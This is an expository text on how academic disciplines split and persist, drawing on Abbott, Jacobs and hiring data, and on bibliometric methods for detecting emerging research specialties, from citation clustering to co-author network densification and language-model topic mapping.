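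### Secure leaders and insecure recruits

The claim that high-status insiders start movements can be reconciled with the idea that scientists change field because they have poor prospects. Both accounts assume that breaking away is risky. In Zloczower's account of physiology, young scientists took the risk because they had little to lose by leaving, while Frickel and Gross argue that senior scientists take it because their careers can survive a failure.

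Each account has some support. A shortage of posts influenced the founders of German experimental psychology, but the most productive American mathematicians barely moved to other fields when Soviet émigrés crowded their own. High-status insiders can also prevent change, since Azoulay and colleagues found that more outsiders entered a subfield after its star scientist died.

One way to reconcile the accounts is to separate the people who start a movement from those who join it. Hollaender already had a large laboratory and contacts in Washington. But federal support for basic research fell by 10 per cent in real terms between 1968 and 1971, and Frickel reports that this gave Oak Ridge scientists a strong reason to take up research with more immediate public benefits. Hollaender could offer them a new direction as their old one lost funding. Frickel and Gross allow for this when they say that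 a tight job market breeds dissent.

The type of movement may also affect who leads it. Frickel and Gross suggest that movements connected to wider social causes tend to have older leaders, who can withstand the professional consequences of becoming political, while younger people more often lead movements that stay within academia. Genetic toxicology fits the first pattern. The phage group fits neither neatly, because Delbrück was an outsider to biology and seems to have moved mainly for intellectual reasons, although emigrating from Germany may have made it easier for him to change subject.

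A better test would use records of who joined a movement and what position they held at the time. The 1969 membership list of the Environmental Mutagen Society provides some of this information. It identifies 55 of the 276 members as administrators, so the society attracted a fair number of well-placed people in its first year. But Frickel's summary of the list does not show how many of the others were young or worried about their next grant.

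## How disciplines split, and why departments outlast the splits

The Environmental Mutagen Society brought together people from many kinds of department around one problem. Researchers within a single discipline, by contrast, often split into camps that argue about methods for decades. Sociologists have long disagreed about whether to measure society or interpret it, yet universities still hire both kinds into the same departments.

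In *Chaos of Disciplines* (2000), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argues that scholars quarrel because of how they classify one another's ideas, and that departments survive because of how American universities teach and hire. Either argument could be right without the other, and the one about departments has more evidence behind it.

### One opposition at three levels

A fern is a fractal because each leaf is a smaller copy of the whole fern, and each leaflet is a smaller copy of the leaf. In *Después de Chaos*, which restates the book's theory, Abbott (2016) applies this idea to pairs of opposed concepts. A fractal distinction is an opposition, such as quantitative versus qualitative, that recurs within each of its sides.

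At the first level, some sociologists work with numbers and others interpret what people say and do. The quantitative sociologists divide again. Some fit linear models to estimate causes, such as how much an extra year of schooling adds to earnings. Others use clustering, which sorts people into groups with similar answers. Clustering uses numbers but produces a description, so Abbott calls it the qualitative version of quantitative work. The qualitative sociologists divide in the same way. Some code cultural material, such as newspaper articles, into categories they can count. Others live among the people they study and interpret what they see, which is the qualitative version of qualitative work.

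The opposition returns at the third level, where even the people who fit causal models, the most quantitative camp, argue about interpretation. Many of them use fixed-effects models, which compare each person with the same person at other times, so that anything constant about the person cannot distort the result. They disagree about whether such a comparison reveals a cause. The answer depends on what "cause" means, which nobody can settle by calculation.

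| First split | Second split | Third split, towards numbers | Third split, towards interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | Causal models | Estimating the size of an effect | Arguing about what "cause" means |
| Quantitative | Clustering | Choosing the number of groups by a formula | Deciding what each group represents |
| Qualitative | Coding texts | Measuring how often two coders agree | Deciding what the categories mean |
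| Qualitative | Living with a group | Counting how often people do something | Working out what it means to them |

The first two splits and the argument over causes come from Abbott. The other entries in the last two columns extend his pattern to ordinary research tasks. Each round of splitting doubles the number of positions, so three rounds give eight.

### Why people misread the labels

Whether research counts as "quantitative" depends on who is describing it, much as Leeds is northern to a Londoner but not to somebody from Aberdeen. Suppose a sociologist codes 2,000 newspaper articles and reports how often they blame poverty on the poor. A colleague who does fieldwork calls her quantitative, and an economist calls her qualitative. Both are right by comparison with their own work, but if they discuss hers without noticing that they are using different comparisons, each will think the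 other has misunderstood it.

Abbott sees an advantage in this vagueness. Two social scientists who have just met can use a few such oppositions to work out how closely related their approaches are, whether they share an office or come from different disciplines. But they have to ask about the details, because they can't tell from the labels alone how far apart they are. The labels are also useful for winning arguments. A scholar can trace both positions back to a distant common ancestor and present the opponent's as a poor version of their own, or ignore everything the two share and make a small local difference look enormous.

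Groups in two disciplines can even swap methods while keeping their original names. Historians traditionally explained particular events, while sociologists looked for general causes. Some historians then adopted causal methods, and somewhat later some sociologists adopted narrative ones. Abbott says the historical sociologists ended up closer in method to mainstream history than to mainstream sociology, and the quantitative historians closer to social science than to history.

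*Die Vielfalt soziologischen Erklärens und die (Un-)Vermeidbarkeit des Eklektizismus* (Adloff and Büttner, 2013) describes a German dispute. Hartmut Esser and Clemens Kroneberg said they no longer belonged to rational choice theory, which explains behaviour by individuals' choices, because they had combined it with two rival traditions. Karl-Dieter Opp, a rational choice theorist, replied that their model was an extension of his own approach. Interpretive sociologists also continued to count Esser as a rational choice theorist. His critics may have classified him correctly, since Adloff and Büttner think he still accepts only one narrow kind of explanation.

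### Splitting, winning and rediscovering

When a field grows, it often splits in a simpler way. Biologists divided into geneticists, ecologists and others, and some geneticists became molecular geneticists, but they are all still biologists. Abbott calls this differentiation and thinks it continues as long as there is enough money and enough posts for everybody to have a subfield of their own.

He expects a different pattern when resources are scarce. Two camps, A and B, fight, and B loses. B's questions don't go away, so some members of A take them up under new names. A now has a B-like wing, whose members still call themselves A. If that wing wins the next fight, it has to take over the questions of the A-like wing it defeated.

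American sociologists went through such a cycle over social order. Talcott Parsons, the dominant figure of the mid-twentieth century, explained order by shared norms and values. Abbott (2004), in *Methods of Discovery*, notes that Parsons could treat social change only as a local breakdown of those norms. His challengers assumed that change was normal and looked for regularities in it. This worked well, but Abbott adds that they more or less forgot to explain stability. In the 1970s the theorists who stressed conflict defeated those who stressed consensus, then faced economists who regarded institutions as an illusion produced by individual behaviour in markets. To answer the economists, the conflict theorists had to defend the stability of social institutions, which had been the consensus theorists' subject.

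A chapter of Abbott's *Chaos of Disciplines* covers social construction, the view that things people take as given, such as crime or race, depend on how people define and treat them. Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann wrote about "symbolic universes", drawing on phenomenological philosophy, and followers of Michel Foucault later wrote about "discourse", drawing on literary theory. Abbott treats the second as a rediscovery of the first, though the new setting changed the idea's meaning. He also followed labelling theory, the view that an act becomes deviant when other people label it so. According to Adloff and Büttner, he used its rise and fall to trace a swing between constructionism and realism in the study of deviance.

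Labelling theorists eventually borrowed from both sides, while constructionist sociologists of science kept dividing into small groups, each more radical than the last, a process Abbott calls fractionation. His theory is compatible with both outcomes, but an observer could not have used his summary to predict which group would do which.

Abbott's other main case is research on stress between 1965 and 1985, where he again found that the oppositions between camps recurred within them. For example, one researcher might predict illness by counting divorces, bereavements and lost jobs, and a critic might object that a divorce can be a relief, so what matters is its meaning to the person. Even if the counters win, they have to decide how much weight to give a divorce. The obvious method is to ask people how upsetting it was, which brings back the critic's question as a technical problem about weights.

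Abbott ties the cycle to careers. When universities stop expanding, young scholars compete harder for promotion and need something that looks new. Reviving an idea that the last generation defeated is a fairly easy way to find it. Adloff and Büttner quote him as writing, "A generation triumphs over its elders, then calmly resurrects their ideas." Crowding, which drove American mathematicians to other topics, may therefore lead social scientists to rename old ones. Researchers could test this with hiring figures, because rediscoveries should become more common in years with little hiring, but Abbott argues from examples.

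### Why the departments stay

The ideas in a discipline can change a great deal while its departments hardly change. Jacobs reports that members of the American Sociological Association had formed 53 special-interest sections by 2011, on subjects from Marxism to the sociology of the body. Two hundred members are enough to start one. But these sections did not become separate undergraduate degrees, and doctoral students still take PhDs in sociology and apply for jobs in sociology departments.

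Abbott's explanation is that a department belongs to two institutions. A sociology department is part of a university, which relies on it to run a degree subject and govern its own staff. It is also part of the national discipline, which is largely the market in which sociology departments hire one another's PhDs. Abbott calls this "dual institutionalization", according to Interdisciplinarity Seminar's post on *The Context of Disciplines* (2014), which summarizes one of the book's chapters.

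This makes the system hard for any one university to leave. If a university replaced its departments with schools of climate and inequality, its new doctors of inequality would have to apply to hundreds of other universities that were advertising for economists and sociologists. Its undergraduates would find that graduate programmes expect a degree in economics. Good students would notice and go elsewhere. The university might gain if all the others changed at once, but no one can arrange that. A university can close a particular department without much difficulty, and the discipline survives because it has departments at hundreds of other universities.

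Control over training helps departments last. Harvard Magazine's *Professionalization in the academy* (2009) describes how disciplines try to monopolise both knowledge and the training of the people who produce it. Lawyers, for example, teach almost all law courses.

American universities did not plan this system. According to the seminar post's summary of Abbott, they were numerous and decentralised, and they were hiring professors unusually fast while the modern disciplines took shape. Aspiring professions also began to require degrees. Menand's *The Marketplace of Ideas* (2010) dates the disciplines to between 1870 and 1915. Jacobs prefers the period after the Second World War, because in 1936 about half of the separate sociology departments had only one sociologist. They disagree mostly about what to date, since the structure existed before the First World War but had very few people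 in it, and a department with one professor cannot split into camps.

Departments are not permanent, though. According to Jacobs, fewer American institutions offered physics degrees around 2010 than thirty years earlier because few undergraduates choose physics. Abbott also concedes that the system is weakening in the United States as universities allocate professors by student demand.

### Fields that borrow their jobs

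If this argument is right, an interdisciplinary centre can be excellent and still shrink, because its members control none of the appointments. Suppose eight professors from psychology, economics and biology found a centre to study addiction. Their students can take a doctorate in addiction studies, but the jobs are in psychology, economics and biology departments, so sensible students take a degree in one of those. When a founder retires, the founder's home department chooses the replacement. If half of the replacements study addiction, the centre will have four professors in the next generation and two in the one after, unless other professors take up the subject.

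The centre's subject may also go out of date. Abbott observes that problems have life cycles, whereas a discipline covers many problems and can move on to new ones. Genetic toxicologists, for example, had less reason to be a separate group once their tests became routine.

Stephen Turner, whose definition of a discipline depends on this kind of hiring, thought that interdisciplinary efforts often fail because they lack a protected job market. Jacobs broadly agrees but thinks Turner left out how a field gets such a market. Its supporters have to persuade universities across the country to adopt it, which requires a broad subject and plenty of undergraduates. Demography has journals, a scholarly association and international meetings, but no undergraduate degrees or separate departments. Demographers usually find posts in sociology, and sometimes in economics, anthropology or public health.

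Biochemistry is in a stronger position. In 2010, 463 American colleges and universities awarded bachelor's degrees in it. Jacobs checked the websites of 383 institutions and found that 147 offered the degree, but only 21 per cent of the 147 had a separate biochemistry department. In most of the others, biochemists had to share hiring decisions with chemists or biologists.

Communication studies did get its own job market. Its first staff came from sociology, psychology and other subjects, but by 2004 nearly 70 per cent of the staff in its programmes had doctorates in communication. Bachelor's degrees in the field rose from just over 10,000 in 1971 to nearly 77,000 in 2008. Jacobs concludes that interdisciplinary fields that last and win their own departments tend to become closed in the same way as the disciplines they came from. A field that wants to stay open to everyone may therefore have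 to let other departments choose its members.

### What hiring records show

In *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore tested how closed the disciplines are by comparing the doctorates and posts of 107,039 tenured and tenure-track staff at American PhD-granting universities from 2011 to 2023. They sorted these into 116 fields and found that 37 per cent of staff worked in a different field from their doctorate. Some had moved only to a neighbouring field, but 17 per cent had crossed between broad areas such as engineering and the social sciences.

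| Field | Staff with a doctorate from another field | Its own PhDs on the staff of other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Political science | 18 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Sociology | 22 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Communication | 34 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Biochemistry | 70 per cent | 72 per cent |
| Neuroscience | 77 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Gender studies | 84 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Computational biology | 88 per cent | 69 per cent |
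| International affairs | 96 per cent | 84 per cent |

The figure for communication is close to the one Jacobs found. Gender studies and international affairs depend on other disciplines, as predicted. The data include only 65 professors with doctorates in gender studies, and about 23 of them hold posts in the field. People with doctorates in other disciplines hold the rest of its 147 posts.

Neuroscience and biochemistry fit the argument less well. Both take most of their staff from other fields, yet nobody expects neuroscience to disappear soon. They also send out about as many people as they take in, because their members have skills that neighbouring fields want. Perhaps a field needs control over posts, regardless of who trained the people who fill them. That would weaken Turner's version of the argument, in which a discipline has to hire its own graduates, more than Jacobs's, in which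 it needs a department.

The records are a limited test of the prediction. Nearly 40 per cent of the staff had links to more than one field through joint departments, so the rates for single fields are rough. The list of 116 fields also leaves out any that failed before 2011, which are the fields the prediction is mainly about.

Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore also found little sign that surplus graduates from crowded fields explain most of the movement. If they did, fields that sent many people out should have hired few outsiders. Instead, fields that sent people out at higher rates also tended to hire outsiders at higher rates. The rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 would mean that the fields came in the same order on both. The study doesn't cover people who left a crowded field and never got a university post, so it doesn't show that crowding is unimportant to individuals.

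By comparing the text of people's papers with the typical papers in each field, the researchers estimated that 77.5 per cent of those who crossed a boundary kept to the same topics. This fits Abbott's view that departments are a stable set of employers whose research can overlap freely. The field label still matters to people looking for a job. Those who crossed took 1.8 years longer than others to get their first tenure-track post, and *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a further disadvantage for people whose doctoral work was interdisciplinary.

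### How far the theory reaches

Abbott based his theory of splitting on the social sciences, and he does not claim it describes physics or biology equally well. He thinks natural scientists aim to fit narrower theories inside more general ones, so that later work builds on earlier work even when it replaces it. After the phage group succeeded, molecular biologists did not have to revive the ideas of the people they had overtaken.

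Even within sociology, the theory may fit too easily. Abbott lists six common oppositions, including realism against constructionism and individuals against groups. Six two-sided choices give 64 possible positions, and a second round gives 4,096. After the fact, almost any quarrel will match some of them, including the division between AI safety and AI ethics, discussed later. In a fair test, people who don't know the outcome would classify the two sides from their early papers and predict which of the losing side's questions the winning side will take up.

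Jacobs says that his account is consistent with Abbott's but doesn't need the fractal pattern, which some readers may mistake for academics arguing in circles. He puts more weight on competition to find new topics and methods. The sociology of disability, for example, gave sociologists a topic that no earlier camp had fought over. He also points out that the arguing stops if no students enroll, because enrollment pays for the academics' posts. The Interdisciplinarity Seminar post criticizes Abbott for mentioning alternatives to the departmental system without developing any of them, which makes it hard to tell whether departments won because they suited universities or because the people who ran them had the power to exclude others.

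Adloff and Büttner are more sympathetic and think sociologists should stop trying to unify their subject. Their opponents, who want every explanation to start from individual action, would say that doing so would mean giving up on progress too early.

Abbott has since extended the theory in ways that answer some of this. In *Methods of Discovery* he treats the oppositions as a tool, and suggests making a positivist move within an interpretive tradition to see what it reveals. John Mohr did this when he applied formal analysis to cultural symbols, which interpretive scholars usually studied. Some of these scholars object that people who now mine large collections of text in this way confuse words with meanings.

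Abbott also distinguishes three layers of social science. Simple records, such as births and deaths, accumulate without much trouble. The most general outlooks, such as the view that society is only individuals interacting, never replace one another. Between these layers are schools of thought that last about a generation. Members of a school start with the facts their idea explains best. Cautious recruits then apply the idea mechanically, while bolder ones add complications to cover harder cases, and it loses its clarity either way. This account allows for real progress within a school, which seemed impossible if scholars endlessly rediscover the same ideas.

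Abbott's newest explanation of why disciplines persist emphasises shared reading more than jobs. Scholars have far more to read than anyone can manage, and a discipline gives them a short list of works that their colleagues have also read. He calls disciplines "lonely hearts clubs" for this reason. Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different expectations about interdisciplinary fields. If shared reading is enough, such a field could last with a good journal and a common set of texts. Demography has had its own journals for decades but still depends on other departments for posts, which favours the explanation based on jobs.

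Neither explanation predicts when a split will produce a new field. Psychologists left philosophy, but sociologists have stayed in one discipline despite dividing into 53 sections. Arguments between camps can be equally fierce in both cases, so the outcome probably depends on whether someone will pay for separate posts. Brint, Proctor and colleagues (2012) studied which subjects became more firmly established at American four-year colleges and universities between 1980 and 2000. Student demand and donor preferences were associated with growth, while labour-market signals and changes in federal funding priorities mattered relatively little.

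## Finding new specialties in publication data

Members of a new specialty usually publish papers before universities create posts and degrees for it, if universities ever do, so bibliometricians have looked for new specialties in databases of papers. An analyst has to choose the papers, link them, sort them into groups, follow the groups over time, and check the result with people who know the subject.

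### Choosing the papers

Keyword searches work well for established subjects but less well for new ones, where researchers have not yet settled on a vocabulary and often use older terms. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, think that finding a field's first papers is probably impossible without knowing what came later, and that most new directions lead nowhere. They instead try to detect the later moment when an idea proves useful and many people adopt it. Analysts can then trace the field back to its first papers.

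Even with hindsight, the results depend on how one searches for a specialty's papers. Bettencourt and Kaiser combined keyword and citation searches and asked experts to vet the records. They found 25,464 authors on carbon nanotubes up to 2005, but in a later paper they report only 4,190 up to 2011. The total number of people who have ever published on a subject cannot fall, so either the searches differed or one of the counts is wrong.

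Authors' names also cause errors. An analyst who keeps only first initials and surnames will count two different J. Wangs as one person, who may seem to connect two groups that have never met. Keeping full names instead splits someone who sometimes omits a middle name into two people.

### Three ways to link papers

The simplest link between papers is direct citation, in which one cites another. Bibliographic coupling, which Myer Kessler proposed in 1963, links two papers that cite the same earlier work. Co-citation, which Henry Small and Irina Marshakova proposed independently in 1973, links two papers that later papers cite together.

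Two papers are bibliographically coupled if they both cite the same older paper, and co-cited if a later paper cites them both. Reference lists never change, so the strength of the coupling is fixed once both papers are published. Co-citation can grow for decades as later researchers cite the two papers together. Bibliographic coupling is therefore better for grouping last month's papers, which few researchers have had time to cite, and co-citation is better for finding the older works a specialty relies on.

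Raw counts favour famous papers, so analysts usually normalise them. One common method divides the number of times two papers are cited together by the square root of the product of their separate citation counts. If one paper has 40 citations, the other has 10, and 10 papers cite both, the score is

10 / √(40 × 10) = 0.5

Two papers with 1,000 and 900 citations that share 10 citing papers have a co-citation score of only about 0.01, and the overlap could easily be an accident. Ten shared citations mean much more when the less known paper has only 10 citations, because everyone who cited it also cited the other.

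Some papers have too few links to be assigned to a topic. In a comparison of methods on 111,616 astronomy papers, described below, 1,479 papers shared no references with any other paper in one team's set. Three other teams, which used direct citation, kept only the largest connected network of papers and left out about 9 per cent of the total. The largest connected group they left out had 48 papers, which they considered too small to be a topic. Leaving it out makes sense for a map of astronomy, but someone looking for new specialties might want to read those 48 papers first.

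### Sorting the network into groups

Analysts next look for groups of papers with many links inside the group and few to the rest. Computer scientists and physicists call this community detection. A common measure of success is modularity, which compares the number of links inside each group with the number expected if the links were placed at random:

Q = (1/m) × Σ (e − γK²/4m)

Here m is the number of links in the whole network, e is the number inside a group, and K is the total number of link ends attached to the group's papers. The sum runs over all groups. The resolution setting, γ, is 1 in the original version. Raising it increases the penalty on large groups, which produces more, smaller groups.

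Suppose a network has 100 links, and one group has 80 link ends and 30 internal links. Chance would give the group 80²/400 = 16 internal links, so it has 14 more than expected. Suppose also that the group consists of two halves, each with 40 link ends and 10 internal links, and that another 10 links connect them. Chance would give each half 4 internal links, so each has 6 more than expected, for a total of 12. The single group therefore scores higher, 14 to 12. If the analyst sets γ to 2, which doubles the number of links expected by chance, the single group scores 30 − 32 = −2 and each half scores 10 − 8 = 2. The analyst would then report two specialties instead of one from the same papers and citations.

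Maximizing modularity can also merge distinct small groups in large networks. Suppose two tight groups have 1,000 link ends each in a network of a million links. Chance would put an average of half a link between them, so merging them raises the modularity score if even one link connects them. The physicists Santo Fortunato and Marc Barthélemy described this limit in 2007. Young specialties are small, so an analyst who maps all of science at a low resolution is likely to miss them.

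Trying every possible grouping would take far too long, so analysts use shortcuts. The Louvain algorithm starts with each paper in its own group and moves papers one at a time to whichever neighbouring group improves the score most. When no move improves the score, it treats each group as a single point and repeats the process. But the algorithm may move a paper that holds a group together, leaving two halves with no link between them.

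Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 25 per cent of the groups in their Louvain results were badly connected and up to 16 per cent were in separate pieces. Their Leiden algorithm adds a check on whether each group should be divided before turning groups into points, which guarantees that every final group is connected. It also runs faster than Louvain. The analyst still has to choose the resolution, and Sjögårde and Ahlgren set theirs by comparison with journals.

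### Following groups and spotting bursts

To see whether a group is new, an analyst can cluster the papers from each period separately and match the results. If a 2024 group has 60 papers, a 2025 group has 80, and 40 papers belong to both, the groups share 40 of 100 different papers, an overlap of 0.4. An analyst who requires an overlap of at least 0.3 to call them the same group would conclude that the group grew, while one who requires 0.5 would conclude that one specialty ended and another formed.

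Another approach is to look for sudden increases in the use of a word or in citations to a paper. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg devised a method that separates lasting rises from ordinary fluctuation. In a simple version, a word is either in a normal state or in a "burst" state with a higher rate of use, and each switch into the burst state carries a penalty. The method finds the sequence of states that best explains the counts after accounting for the penalties.

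Suppose a database adds 1,000 papers a year for ten years, 2 per cent of papers normally use the word "qubit", and the burst rate is 4 per cent. If 35 papers use the word in a given year, the burst rate fits the count better than the normal rate by 4.4 points on a logarithmic scale. If 30 papers use it, the difference is 0.8. With a standard penalty of ln 10, or about 2.3, one year with 35 papers counts as a burst and one year with 30 does not. Three consecutive years with 30 papers have a combined difference of 2.4, so together they narrowly qualify as a burst.

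Chaomei Chen's CiteSpace, a free program, combines burst detection with co-citation analysis. It finds terms that have suddenly become common and connects them to the older papers that articles using those terms cite together. Chen used it to map research on botulinum toxin.

A burst in the use of a word does not always mark a new specialty. Bettencourt and Kaiser warn that many bursts come from hype on blogs and message boards and may not reflect the judgment of the smaller community that does the research. A new instrument, a change in a funder's vocabulary or a pandemic could also lead many people to start using a word without creating a specialty.

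### When groups of co-authors join up

Citations can link people who have never met, but co-authors have at least worked on the same paper. In seven of the eight fields that Bettencourt and colleagues studied in 2009, small groups of co-authors joined into one large network as the fields developed. They measured the change by comparing the number of authors, N, with the number of co-author links, E, which fitted the equation

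E = A × N^δ

Here A is a constant for each field, and δ is the densification exponent, which is different from the exponent α that relates new authors to new papers. As a field grows, the average number of co-authors per author stays the same if δ is 1 and rises if δ is above 1. With a δ of 1.36, as in string theory, doubling the number of authors multiplies the number of co-author links by about 2.6, so the average author has about 28 per cent more co-authors.

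Bettencourt and Kaiser's 2008 report gives the exponents for the original eight fields. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015), the same two researchers dropped cold fusion, added nanotechnology and sustainability science, and estimated how many authors each field had when its network joined up:

| Field | Densification exponent | Change in links per author when authors double | Authors when the network joined |
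|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | +30 per cent | 114 |
| String theory | 1.36 | +28 per cent | 915 |
| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | +28 per cent | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | +21 per cent | 6,285 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | +16 per cent | 228 |
| Quantum computing | 1.21 | +16 per cent | 171 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | +13 per cent | 157 |
| Scrapie and prions | 1.12 | +9 per cent | 61 |
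| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | +4 per cent | 18 |
| Cold fusion | 0.99 | −1 per cent | Never |

Cold fusion research began with a 1989 claim in Utah to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. By 2005 it had attracted 1,637 authors and produced 871 publications, but the authors remained in scattered groups. Bettencourt and Kaiser think this happened because nobody found a convincing experiment or theory that the groups could share. Quantum computing also grew a little before 1994–95, but it started becoming denser only after researchers found important quantum algorithms.

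Separate groups of co-authors joined into one main network when the average author had between about 1.7 and 4 co-authors in the field. In a network linked at random, a large connected piece appears once people average more than one link each. The threshold is higher in scientific networks because a paper by five people gives each of them four links but connects them to nobody outside the team. After the groups joined, the longest chain of co-authors needed to connect any two people in the main network stayed at about 12 to 14 steps in most fields, even as the fields grew.

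Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that postdoctoral researchers do much of the joining, because they move to a new institution every few years and write papers at each. Biomedical postdocs stay about a third longer in each post than those in physics and astronomy, which might explain why the biomedical fields densify more slowly. This explanation is plausible but untested. They also mention that H5N1 influenza may have a low exponent because public alarm drove the research, which may not have needed different methods from those used on other flu viruses.

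The critical sizes range from 18 authors to 6,285, so there is no general number at which a field forms. When the critical size is 18 authors, one paper by a large team could supply most of the "giant" component.

Bettencourt and Kaiser also argued that the networks of authors in successful fields all joined up in the same mathematical way, much as different liquids boil in the same way at different temperatures. They estimated a single exponent for how the largest group's share of authors rises after the critical point. Their estimate was about 0.35 in 2008 and 0.50 in 2015, when they allowed for the small size of real networks. They describe the evidence for a universal pattern as suggestive, and say that the data near the critical point were limited and noisy for most fields.

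### Does joining up identify a field?

Seven successes and one famous failure are a poor test because they leave out ordinary failures, such as an idea that forty people tried and dropped, and because the researchers knew how each field had turned out.

Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, used a topic model to identify fields instead of choosing them by hand. They took 189,000 articles on condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, from an online preprint archive. The model, which groups words that tend to occur together, sorted the titles and abstracts into 50 topics without information about authors or dates. Citron and Way then built a co-author network for each topic from the articles that belonged mostly to it, usually 100 to 3,000 articles.

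In 22 of the 50 topics, scattered groups first formed a loose chain and then a dense network, as Bettencourt and colleagues had found. In 17, one large group formed but had not become dense. Nine showed little or no sign of joining. Randomly chosen articles behaved very differently from those in the joined topics, so the pattern reflects research communities, not just large numbers of papers.

Citron and Way repeated the analysis on 660,000 articles in the Web of Science. Ten experimental topics formed large networks there but not in the preprint archive, which experimenters used less. If these ten count as joined, the total is 32 of 50. An analyst using only the archive would have missed some active experimental communities. Citron and Way also point out that a field can be well established without joining if its laboratories seldom write papers together.

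Earlier studies had treated every co-authorship as permanent, so two people who wrote one paper in 1993 were still linked in 2015. Citron and Way's most serious finding is that the large network often formed much more slowly, or not at all, when they removed links that researchers had not renewed within two or five years. The quantum computing network hardly changed with a five-year limit, because its researchers kept working together. But in some topics the large network consisted mostly of old contacts, which could not help a newcomer find a collaborator.

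Joining up is also too common to identify a specialty. Bettencourt and Kaiser cite evidence that the whole preprint archive and all US patents went through similar transitions, though neither is a single field. They conclude that a joined network is probably necessary for a breakthrough but does not prove that one has happened.

### Checking the map with people

An analyst can also ask researchers whether the groups make sense to them. John Law and his colleagues did this in the 1980s with a map of research on acidification, the damage caused by acid rain. The scientists recognised the themes and thought the list reasonable. It was harder to check whether the map showed the right relations between the themes, because each scientist had a different view of the subject.

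In *Modeling the Invisible College* (2006), Alesia Zuccala studied mathematicians who work on singularity theory. She compared a map of which authors were cited together with interviews and her own observation of the mathematicians. Interviews can show whether two people who are close on a map work together, compete or have never spoken, and observation can reveal contacts that people forget to mention. This method is hard to scale, since one person cannot interview the members of hundreds of specialties. Because the mathematicians were already a known community with an accepted name, the study is a better test of whether a map can describe an existing specialty than of whether it can find a new one.

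Without interviews, analysts can at least compare one another's maps. Velden, Boyack and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of topic extraction approaches and their results*, describe an exercise in which several teams sorted the same 111,616 astronomy papers, published in 59 journals between 2003 and 2010. Velden and colleagues compared eight of the resulting maps:

| How the team linked the papers | Sorting method | Topics | Papers covered |
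|---|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | Smart Local Moving, an improved Louvain | 22 | 91 per cent |
| Direct citation | Infomap | 22 | 91 per cent |
| Direct citation | Memetic search | 111, overlapping | 91 per cent |
| Bibliographic coupling | Louvain | 13 | 97 per cent |
| Coupling and shared terms | Louvain | 11 | 98 per cent |
| Similar words and other details | Louvain | 32 | 100 per cent |
| Similar words and other details | k-means | 31 | 100 per cent |
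| Direct citation, within a map of all science | Smart Local Moving | 555 | 96 per cent |

The number of topics ranges from 11 to 555, partly because of the resolution setting. The team that used Smart Local Moving produced maps with 22, 42, 115 and 434 topics from the same links. Velden and colleagues chose the 22-topic map because the Infomap team also had 22 topics, so the match between the first two rows is not evidence that astronomy has 22 topics.

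The memetic method, which combines random changes with systematic search, allowed a paper to belong to several topics. Its largest topic in the comparison contained 71,488 papers, about 70 per cent of those it covered, and smaller topics lay inside larger ones. This overlap and nesting may be closer to how scientists think of their subjects than assigning each paper to one topic, but it makes a count of specialties almost meaningless.

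The choice of papers mattered as well. Kevin Boyack, who made the map with 555 topics, placed the astronomy papers in a much larger map that included other sciences. He found that some topics appeared only because astronomy had been mapped without its neighbouring fields. Two other members of the group, Shenghui Wang and Rob Koopman, concluded from their own comparison that the results depended more on how the papers were linked than on which algorithm sorted them.

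Velden and colleagues did not choose a best map, because they thought astronomers could divide the subject in several equally valid ways. They compared maps in pairs, measuring how much a paper's position on one map helps predict its position on the other. A group of papers that appears on maps built from citation links and on maps built from shared words, and at several resolutions, is a much better candidate for a new specialty than one that appears on a single map. But two maps can also agree because both are missing the same papers, so agreement doesn't replace interviews.

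### Language models as readers

Researchers also use language models to group papers by their text, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried new ways of doing this. Researchers can find new work sooner from text than from citations, because a paper has an abstract on the day it appears but may wait a year or more to be cited. Programs turn each abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and then cluster the embeddings.

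*SciTopic* (2025) describes a way to improve the embeddings by moving closely related topics further apart. A language model examines documents in sets of three, and the method uses its judgments to adjust the embeddings.

*Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) uses a language model to check the clusters. The researchers sorted 1,519 abstracts from the journal *PNAS* into seven clusters, and the model gave each cluster a title. The model then reclassified the abstracts using descriptions of the topics, with the option of choosing "Other". The researchers kept a topic, and left it out of the next round, if the two classifications agreed on it at a level of 0.60 or higher. They ran nine rounds.

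The researchers chose 0.60 as a threshold, so it does not measure how often the model was right. A cluster that passes has a theme that a model can describe and recognise again, but many themes that aren't specialties would also pass. "Studies of zebrafish", for instance, is easy to recognise but includes people who have little in common beyond the animal they study.

Other researchers use models to classify papers into existing categories. *Automating Categorization of Scientific Texts with In-Context Learning and Prompt-Chaining* (2026) explains that this is attractive because classification schemes are complicated and researchers dislike filling them in. Existing schemes also handle new subjects badly. The Dewey Decimal system, which many libraries use, allows at most a thousand categories, and the Association for Computing Machinery's scheme covers only computer science.

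A classifier's accuracy is usually the share of papers it puts in the same category as a human expert or an existing database does. This works for old subjects, but a new specialty has no category yet, so a classifier that puts its papers into the nearest old one can score perfectly and miss the specialty altogether. A better measure for finding new specialties is how many real ones a method flags before experts agree that they exist, and how many false alarms it raises. Analysts could measure this by running a method on papers up to, say, 2005 and checking the results against what had happened by 2015. They would need a model that had not been trained on later texts, because the training data of a 2025 language model includes texts showing that quantum computing succeeded.

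Language models can also name clusters, as *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) describes. The astronomy teams had listed the terms that best distinguished each cluster, some of them from a thesaurus of 1,915 astronomical terms. A model can write a readable title and is not limited to a fixed vocabulary. But a fluent name may lead readers to mistake an accidental cluster for a real community, an error Chubin warned about.

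### What papers leave out

Publication records contain almost no information about jobs. Many papers list the author's department, but not whether the university would refill the author's post with someone in the same specialty. When a demographer in a sociology department retires, the university may hire another demographer or a specialist in crime, and a map of publications looks the same in both cases until then. Analysts need job advertisements, hiring records and degree lists to tell a busy research area from a lasting specialty.

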